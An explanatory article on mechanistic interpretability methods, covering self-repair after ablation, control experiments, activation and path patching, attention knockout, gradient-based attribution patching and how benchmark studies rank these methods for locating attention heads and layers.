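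Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so this step amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. Zero ablation strengthened the rescaling most consistently. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation did so every time, compared with 91% for resample ablation.

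The logit difference is less sensitive to this effect. If the difference is 3 and the head contributes 0.5, removing the head leaves 2.5, which the same rescaling raises to 1.02 × 2.5 = 2.55. The measured loss is then 0.45 instead of 0.5. Rescaling cannot explain the backups in GPT-2 small, because they stood out even more clearly when Gong and colleagues kept the scale fixed.

### Backups that were active all along

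Some self-repair occurs because heads that were already working against the correct answer do so less, rather than because a component responds to the damage. In GPT-2 small, two heads push down the score of the correct name. They push it down less once the Name Movers are removed, so the score falls less than one would expect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

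Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured what later components contributed at each dose. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 later components they tested followed a straight line:

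$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the answer more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. For example, a component with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −1 takes 0.5 away from the right answer in the intact model and adds 0.5 once the signal is gone. Zeroing a head tests only one level of removal, so it could not have shown whether a component's effect changes linearly with the signal or switches abruptly.

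The lines also held at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, but only between −1 and 1. The share of counterweights may not be typical, because the main experiment covers one task and they chose the 81 components whose weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' figures, in which the eight backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the Name Movers and so were less dormant than head B in the example.

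Components often oppose each other in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream as models process ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversal grew or shrank with the previous layer's output. Removing a head from such a layer should therefore make the next layer reverse less, which a researcher could mistake for a backup compensating for the loss.

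GPT-2 does not show this pattern, although much of the detailed work on self-repair was done on that model. Patrawala and colleagues also found that the reversals were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, and that "Today" was among the most affected words in Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences that state a time horizon contain many such tokens, so the loss from removing one head may be a particularly poor estimate of what that head contributes in those sentences.

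### Controls to look for

Each of the following controls tests a different innocent explanation for the size of a loss.

| Control | Explanation it tests | How to apply it to horizon heads |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Removing any few heads does this much damage | Remove equally many heads from anywhere in the model, many times |
| Heads from the same layer | The layer is sensitive, whichever heads one removes | Swap each chosen head for another from its layer |
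| Held-out data | The heads ranked highly by chance | Choose heads on some sentence pairs and measure the loss on others |
| Unrelated task | The removal harms the model in general | Measure the loss on another task that the model does well |
| Joint removal | Other heads cover for the removed one | Remove the heads singly and together, and compare the joint loss with the sum |

Huang used the first four but did not remove heads jointly, so the study may have missed pairs like A and B.

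One random set of heads is not enough for a comparison. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed five heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMo 1B, and accuracy on the name task fell by 32 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the chosen heads look uniquely important. When Xu drew ten random sets instead, removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The chosen heads still stood out, but much less than they had against the single random set.

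The number of draws also limits how small a p-value can be. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen heads, then p is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. With 20 draws, p cannot fall below 0.048, while Huang's 1,000 draws allow a value as low as 0.001. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images, started with 20 draws. The random sets varied so widely on its measure of steering that it repeated two of the comparisons with 250 draws.

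Same-layer controls are less useful in the earliest layers, where removing almost any heads can harm performance. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing Xu's five chosen heads from OLMo lowered the score by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5. This makes it hard to see what is special about the chosen five.

Xu's results for Pythia 1B show why joint removal matters. Removing five heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Together, these changes would give a 26-point drop, but removing both groups at once lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Anyone who tested only the first group would have concluded that those heads were useless or harmful.

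*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports the most extensive test on unrelated tasks. It covers six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find the heads and MLPs that mattered most, then removed them all at once and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. In most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads and MLPs.

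But removing the components chosen for a different task did almost as much damage. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. The chosen sets overlapped heavily between tasks, mainly because they contained many of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared had general-purpose roles. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the lack of specificity.

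## Swapping activations between two runs

Replacing a head's output with zeros or an average shows how much worse the model does without it, but not which information in it mattered. Activation patching changes only the information that differs between two matched sentences. It also lets a researcher put a component's normal output into a run that gives the other answer and see whether the original answer comes back.

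### One patch, step by step

Suppose the clean sentence ends with "next year", the corrupted one ends with "this week", and the rest is identical. To test the invented head 6 in layer 3 at the final quotation mark, a researcher needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence, record the logit difference and save the head's output at the quotation mark.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the logit difference.
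3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the head's output at the quotation mark with the saved vector. All later components then work from the altered residual stream.

The normalised recovery compares the third logit difference with the other two.

To test a layer, the researcher overwrites the whole residual stream at one position, for example after layer 10. High recovery means that the information had reached that position by layer 10, not that layer 10 computed it, because the vector holds everything that earlier components wrote there. Before the first layer, patching both words of the time phrase restores the clean answer completely, because it makes the two inputs identical. After the last layer, patching the quotation mark does the same, because the logits come from that vector alone. In between, recovery falls at the phrase and rises at the quotation mark in the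 layers where heads move the information.

A single head's output is only one term in the residual stream, so patching it usually recovers much less than patching the whole stream. Patching heads individually also takes many more runs. Testing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 102,400 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts.

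The meaning of a head's score depends on the position at which the head is patched. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* patched heads while models wrote out deductions step by step, choosing a premise and then a rule. At positions where the two prompts differ, a high score suggests the head reads the changed fact or rule. At the position just before the model's choice, a high score suggests the head helps make that choice. In all five models, heads of the first kind were mostly in earlier layers than heads of the second.

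### Enough to restore the answer, or needed to keep it

Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and they illustrate this with AND and OR gates.

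In an AND case, one head might copy a number and another a unit of time, and the model answers "long" only if both are large. If the clean sentence contains "in eighty weeks" and the corrupted one contains "in two days", restoring only one head gives the model "eighty days" or "two weeks", which it still labels "short". In an OR case, one head might copy "estate plan" and another "in ten years", and either is enough for "long".

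| Patch | AND: both heads needed | OR: either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| One clean head output into the corrupted run | Still "short" | "Long" |
| Both clean head outputs into the corrupted run | "Long" | "Long" |
| One corrupted head output into the clean run | "Short" | Still "long" |
| Both corrupted head outputs into the clean run | "Short" | "Short" |

A researcher who only restores heads one at a time will miss both heads when the output needs both of them (an AND gate), and one who only corrupts them one at a time will miss both when either is enough (an OR gate). In real models, a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and heads that back each other up behave like an OR gate.

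Denoising also favours late components. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, because the saved value already reflects the clean output of the head. Restoring only the head's output does not bring it back if "Peace" is still corrupted. A component that passes the sufficiency test may therefore only relay a result that earlier components produced. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

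In the deduction study, the decision heads passed both tests. For each kind of choice, the researchers tested the top 3% of heads together on new examples. Their clean outputs restored nearly all of the logit difference when the model chose a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% when it decided whether to stop adding premises. Corrupting the same heads in the clean run largely removed the model's preference for the clean answer. Most groups of reading heads did much worse on both tests. The researchers attribute this to many heads carrying overlapping information, so that restoring a few is not enough to recover the answer, and other heads compensate when a few are corrupted.

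### Patching the weights, the values or both

A head's output can differ between two runs because the head reads from different positions or because the information at those positions differs. Patching the attention weights and the value vectors separately distinguishes these two causes. Suppose a head reads from two positions, and each position's value is the amount it would add to the logit difference if its attention weight were 1.

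| Weights | Values | Head's contribution | Change from corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted (0.3, 0.7) | Corrupted (1, 0) | 0.3 | – |
| Clean (0.8, 0.2) | Corrupted (1, 0) | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Corrupted (0.3, 0.7) | Clean (2, 0) | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Clean (0.8, 0.2) | Clean (2, 0) | 1.6 | +1.3 |

The separate effects add up to 0.8, but patching both adds 1.3. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are patched, because the head then gives 0.5 more weight to a value that is larger by 1.

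In the opposite direction, starting from the clean run, corrupted weights lower the contribution from 1.6 to 0.6, and corrupted values lower it to 0.8. The weights therefore seem to explain 77% of the difference in this direction, compared with 38% in the other. Reporting only one of these figures can make attention look minor or dominant, so a study should report both, along with the joint effect.

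The clean weights must come from after the softmax so that they still sum to 1, and the two prompts must line up token by token. In most recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to run models more efficiently. Overwriting the shared values changes every head in the group, so a test of one head must change only the copy that head uses. Beyond the first layer, the values also depend on the output of earlier heads, so an effect of the values may come from attention in an earlier layer.

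### Attention knockout

Attention knockout needs only one prompt. It stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly.

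Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in all heads of several neighbouring layers. In the middle to upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject later.

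Knockout shows where important information moves, but not which components produced it. To find the source, Geva and colleagues removed the output of ten successive layers at the subject's last token. They then measured what share of the words this position's vector pointed to were related to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. On this account, early MLPs add facts about the subject, and later heads pick out the one needed to complete the statement. These roles may differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers matter more than MLPs at the same position.

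The main limit of knockout, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge, is that information can leak through earlier layers. If information from "in five years" has already reached the full stop, the horizon can still pass from there to the quotation mark when the quotation mark's attention to the phrase is blocked. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem, which is why they used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. But blocking all the heads in nine layers can't show which layer matters, let alone which head.

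A large drop can also mislead, because blocking a position such as an attention sink raises the weights on all the others. For horizon classification, a useful control would be to block a position that receives similar weight but is unrelated to time. Patching in the weights from a matched prompt also avoids the problem, since the head then uses weights that the model itself produced.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

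When a patch changes a head's output, every later component can respond, so the measured effect combines many routes. Path patching limits the change to the route between one component (the sender) and another (the receiver). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in the name task, where "John" appears twice. Their second input has the same wording but three unrelated names. The method takes four runs:

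1. Run the model on the original sentence and save all head outputs.
2. Run it on the sentence with unrelated names and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence with the sender's output from the second run. Keep every other head fixed at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and save the input that would reach the receiver.
4. Run it on the original sentence again, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it respond normally.

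Fixing the other heads in the third run blocks routes through them. The change in the logit difference in the fourth run therefore measures the sender's effect through this receiver, which the sender can reach directly or through MLPs.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. With the final residual stream as the receiver, the three Name Movers gave the strongest support for the right name. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of various names through the heads' value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

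The next question was why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". When paths into the Name Movers' queries were patched, four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a clear effect. Patching all four paths together made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four the S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They change where the Name Movers attend, and the Name Movers then copy "Mary" to the last position. A ranking of heads by direct contribution to the logit difference would probably miss the S-Inhibition Heads, even though the answer depends on them.

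The S-Inhibition Heads' signals could reduce the Name Movers' attention to the name "John" or to the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on altered sentences, and measured the logit difference.

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
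| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Replaced by a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". The results fit a simple sum fairly well:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal comes from earlier heads that act at the second "John". Some of these heads attend to the first "John" and others to the token after it. The S-Inhibition Heads receive the earlier heads' output through their own values.

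The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller set of heads without the backups came even closer to the full model, so this test is not very demanding. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compared the results. The results stayed close for random subsets, but when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets where the results differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model can use.

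The mechanism did predict a new kind of error. If the model avoids repeated names, a second "Mary" should make it wrongly favor "John" more often. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John".

Other studies use the term "path patching" more loosely. The deduction study allows other components to change when it changes the sender, so the links it finds between heads include indirect routes. These links are also biased towards receivers that have a large effect on the output anyway. An arrow between two heads in a diagram of such a circuit doesn't show that one reads the other's output directly.

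### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Path patching can identify the heads that direct another head's attention, but Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to work out what information those heads pass on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that breaks the attention score itself into interpretable parts. The method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a residual stream vector as a sum of a few features. Researchers can often describe such a feature in words, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

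Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so the score before the softmax splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \frac{f_i W_Q W_K^\top f_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the position that attends, and $b_j$ is the strength of feature $f_j$ at the position it might attend to. Suppose a feature for "a label comes next" has strength 2 at the quotation mark, a feature for "duration" has strength 3 at "years", and the fraction for this pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the weight on "years" relative to other positions by about 20.

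Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to every link between features in neighbouring layers, which lets them identify the heads worth examining.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and must continue a second one that breaks off after "Aunt". An earlier version of Anthropic's method treated the attention weights as fixed, so it could show only that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention. The new method shows that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other aunts' names.

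Another example uses two questions, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from "banana", and that input doesn't clearly explain why one answer is "Yes" and the other "No". The cases differ in which heads carry the input. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't, so attention makes the comparison as well as moving its result. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed which of them attended to "banana" and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

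The method explains attention scores rather than weights. A position may receive a large weight because its own score is high or because all the others are low, and researchers still have to check for the second case by hand. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, part of the score also depends on word order, which the residual stream features don't contain. The autoencoders also leave some of each vector unexplained, and in a multiple-choice example the unexplained part hid how the model had recognised the correct answer. The evidence so far comes from a few example prompts, though the interventions on them are more convincing than an attention map would be.

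### Faster approximations

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once from a gradient. If $a$ is a component's activation in one run, $a'$ is its activation in the other, and $M$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient describes the effect of a small change, so multiplying it by the whole change assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. Estimating the effects for one pair of sentences takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the connections between components.

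The estimate can be poor when the effect is nonlinear. In the example with weights and values, the logit difference rises by 1.3 when both change. At the corrupted run, the gradient is 1 for the weight on the first position and 0.3 for its value. The estimate is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, which omits the 0.5 that comes from changing both together.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. Halfway between them, the weight is 0.55 and the value is 1.5, so the estimate becomes 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.3, which is exact. Real models are more complicated, so they need more steps. One version moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, often in five steps. Another moves the activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

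Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response (how far it departs from a straight line) was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component made the estimates worse.

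Their remedy computes the network's curvature along the direction of the patch and adds it to the estimate. In the worked example, this supplies exactly the missing 0.5. The ratio of the correction to the first estimate, here 0.5/0.8 = 0.63, also helps identify estimates that may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang suggest making a quick first estimate for every head and correcting only those with a high ratio. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. However, the correction treats each component separately, so it cannot reveal two heads that matter only together.

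Other remedies change how the gradient passes back through the network. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) replaces the standard gradient in edge attribution patching, partly because the softmax redistributes weight between positions in ways that bias the estimate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement called RelP that needs no interpolation steps.

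### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the same tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used each method to rank the parts of a model, built circuits of ten sizes from the highest-ranked parts, and patched everything outside each circuit with activations from a second prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's logit difference a circuit keeps, on a scale where 0 is the result with everything patched and 1 is the full model's result. The table shows the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. "Names" is the "Mary" and "John" task.

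| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1-8B | Simple multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on edges (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
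| Integrated gradients on edges (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients with interpolated inputs had the best average across all tasks on both of the benchmark's measures. Plain attribution patching did almost as well on average and did better on both of these Llama question tasks, so the extra steps don't always help.

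Surprisingly, exact patching did badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. Like the approximations, it also tests one edge at a time. Effects measured separately may not add up when many edges change together, so measuring each one exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

The poor scores for whole components are weaker evidence about attention heads than they seem. The benchmark counts a head as if the circuit included all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of heads uses up its size limit quickly. The distance measure also averages over circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with under 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the score. A method that recovered nothing below 2% of the edges and everything above it would still score about 0.02. Differences between 0.01 and 0.03 are therefore little evidence about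 the very small circuits that most location claims concern.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods that three teams tested on the same benchmark later in 2025. A method that drops edges with inconsistent effects got most of the best distance scores, but its gains were small, and it scored 0.45 on simple multiple choice in Llama, far worse than plain attribution patching. Averaging the rankings of several methods did best on the benchmark's other measure, which is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. On that measure, circuits made of whole components scored highest on simple multiple choice in Llama. The choice between heads and edges therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to find parts that support the answer or to reproduce the model's behaviour.

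### How stable the circuits are

The circuit researchers find can change when they draw a new sample of prompts from the same task. One team in the shared task found that integrated gradients gave some edges positive scores in one sample and negative scores in another, so the same edge could seem to support the right answer in one study and oppose it in the next. The team resampled its training prompts many times and kept only the edges whose scores kept the same sign.

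The choice of replacement activations also affects the result. For the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when Mueller and colleagues used activations from a matched prompt to find the circuit and 0.29 when they used averages. This comparison favours matched prompts because the benchmark also tests circuits with them, but it shows that the same formula can select quite different edges. The output measure needs checking too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how an earlier number influences a model's later estimate, checks that its score tracks that influence before using it to look for a circuit.

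Some results are more robust. The decision heads in the deduction study had similar effects in three prompt formats, although the researchers had picked them using only one. Removing the heads for all three kinds of choice lowered accuracy to near or below chance on two established reasoning tests. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell less, but still noticeably in some models, so the heads are important for deduction but not used only for it.

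Stability across models is harder to establish. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected which name the model chose, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names. Even within one model, the overlap between two circuits can understate their agreement, as it does for the circuits that copy rare and common tokens.

A search for horizon heads could combine these methods to reduce the number of patched runs. Exact patching of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, in both directions and on 200 pairs of sentences, takes 409,600 patched runs. Attribution patching on several resamples of the pairs could reduce the list to 30 heads with consistent signs, and patching those exactly would take 12,000 runs. The shortlisted heads would still need to be patched jointly, because a gradient taken at either run can miss heads that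 compensate for one another.

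## What it means when a task appears in early or middle layers

Many studies locate a task in a layer or range of layers rather than in a set of heads. A claim that a model handles tense "around layer 16" can rest on any of four results: heads in that layer attend to the relevant tokens, a probe recovers the answer there, removing the layer's output hurts performance, or patching it restores the answer. These results often point to different layers of the same model, and each can point to the first or last layers for reasons unrelated to the task.

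### Four results that share a name

For horizon classification, the four results would look like this.

| Result at layer 10 | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heads at the quotation mark attend to "in five years" | These heads read from that position in this layer | Whether what they copy affects the answer |
| A probe separates short-term from long-term sentences | Layer 10 or an earlier one has written the information there | Whether later layers use it |
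| Removing the layer's attention output lowers the logit difference | The model relies on something in that output | Whether that something concerns time |
| Patching the layer from the matched sentence restores the answer | The patched activations carry enough of the difference between the sentences | Which layer computed it |

Attention to the relevant tokens is the weakest of these results, and it needs a comparison with cases where the behaviour is absent. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is" without using the obvious word. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the cases where it used the word anyway, but also in 93% of the cases where it obeyed, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures.

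Probing and patching can give different results at the same layer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes, then patched it by swapping activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, a probe recovered little about the total from the positions that show the shapes, yet swapping the activation at one of those positions could change the model's answer. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy at these positions rose above 90%, but swapping their activations had no effect.

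The mismatch was reversed at the position from which the model reads its answer, which corresponds to the quotation mark in the horizon prompt. A probe could read the count there by the middle layers, but swapping that position changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention keeps adding information to the answer position after the middle layers, so a patch made in those layers comes too early to determine the answer.

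Probe accuracy also rarely singles out one layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a flexible enough probe can tell the study's tasks apart at any depth, because words such as "True" and "and" identify them. A probe limited to a single direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but changing the activations along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

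*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for spatial and temporal information improved over the early layers and levelled off around the middle layers. But the model may not use much of the information a probe finds there. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing internal features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

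### A three-layer classifier of time series

Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, patched every layer and head of a small model, which has three layers of eight heads. The model identifies which of nine speakers produced a recording of a spoken Japanese vowel, given as 25 time steps with 12 numbers per step. It labels 97.6% of the test recordings correctly.

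For each test, Kalnāre and colleagues took two recordings of the same speaker, one the model classified with near certainty and one it got wrong. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the probability of the right speaker rose.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before patching | 0.107 | 0.185 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.893 | 0.815 |
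| Gain from all heads of layer 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Gain from all heads of layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Gain from all heads of layer 2 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the single-head gains in layer 0 | 3.40 | 0.59 |
| Leading head in layer 0 | Head 6 (0.68) | Head 3 (0.19) |

On the first pair, patching any one of the three layers comes close to the largest possible gain. The three gains add up to 2.58, almost three times that maximum, so they cannot be shares of the task. They are consistent with a signal that passes through all three layers and can be restored by patching any of them. Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that the earliest layer carries the most critical signal. Layer 0 has the largest gain on both pairs, but on the first pair its gain is only 0.07 higher than layer 2's.

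On the first pair, the gains from patching each head in layer 0 separately add up to 3.40, but patching all eight together adds only 0.89. This suggests redundancy, since several heads can each produce much of the combined gain alone. Head 6 adds 0.68, head 7 adds 0.58 and head 4 adds 0.54.

However, the probability scale exaggerates the overlap because a probability cannot exceed 1. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no upper limit. Head 6 raises the answer's log-odds from −2.1 to 1.3, a gain of 3.4, and the gains of all eight heads add up to about 18. Heads with entirely separate evidence would therefore also raise the probability to almost exactly 1, a joint gain of 0.89.

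In layer 2, by contrast, the heads appear to work better in combination when gains are measured in probability. Their separate gains add up to 0.59, while their joint gain is 0.82. In log-odds, the two figures are about 4.8 and 4.7, so the gains are close to additive. On the second pair, where layer 0 stays below the ceiling, its single-head gains add up to slightly less than the joint gain, so there is no sign of redundancy there.

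The ranking of heads also differs between the two pairs. Head 6 ranks first on the first pair but second, behind head 3, on the other. Heads 0 and 5 each add at least 0.40 to the probability on the first pair but lower it on the second. The model misclassified only nine test recordings, so testing all of them would have been feasible.

Kalnāre and colleagues write that patching any of five heads in layer 0 raises the probability above 0.78, but according to their heat map, only head 6 does, raising it to 0.79. The other four raise it to 0.55, 0.65, 0.51 and 0.69.

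Head 6's attention is concentrated on a few time steps, mainly near the end of the recording. Patching the head one time step at a time had the largest effects at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23, so attention and patching seem to agree only about the late steps.

Even that agreement is weak evidence, because the attention weights show which steps the head reads from, while patching replaces what the head writes at a step. What it writes there may come from anywhere in the recording. The researchers nevertheless use the patching results to draw arrows from input steps to heads in their causal graph. Some of the late attention may also go to padding, since they fill up shorter recordings with zeros.

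### Why the first and last layers stand out

Patching the first layer can come close to replacing the input. In the vowel model, patching layer 0 overwrites the output of every head at all 25 steps with output from a better recording of the same speaker. Only the path that bypasses attention still carries information from the misclassified recording. A high gain mainly shows that the rest of the model works when it receives the better recording. The two recordings differ throughout, so the result does not isolate any particular feature of the voice. Three convolutional layers also process the input before layer 0, blending up to nine neighbouring steps into each vector.

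Removing an early layer tends to do general damage, since every later layer depends on its output. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers one at a time in transformers that make predictions from tables. Skipping a layer usually did little harm, but in most of the models, skipping the first layer was unusually damaging. Huang's early heads in GPT-2 small probably fit this pattern, because they mattered for sums as well as for copying.

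*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that takes a shortcut based on names on 66.9% of the items that test for it. Removing all the heads in a single layer lowered this rate by at least five points in layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15. Blocking only the attention that reads the names had an effect of that size in different layers (13, 16, 17 and 20). Layers 0 and 2 affect the behaviour, but they don't seem to be where the model reads the names.

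A component can also be necessary because later layers depend on the size of its output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits each layer's attention output into small parts. In layer 3, removing all but one of the parts it had linked to the task lowered the probability of the right token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining part, which acts like a constant offset, essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the usual size of the activations. This is another reason to prefer mean ablation to zeroing when comparing layers.

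Patching the residual stream in the last layers succeeds because few or no layers remain to undo the change. Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run in which the word was not forbidden. Where the model had obeyed the prohibition, this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17, but raised it by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last, so patching it necessarily produces the full effect. Replacing a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

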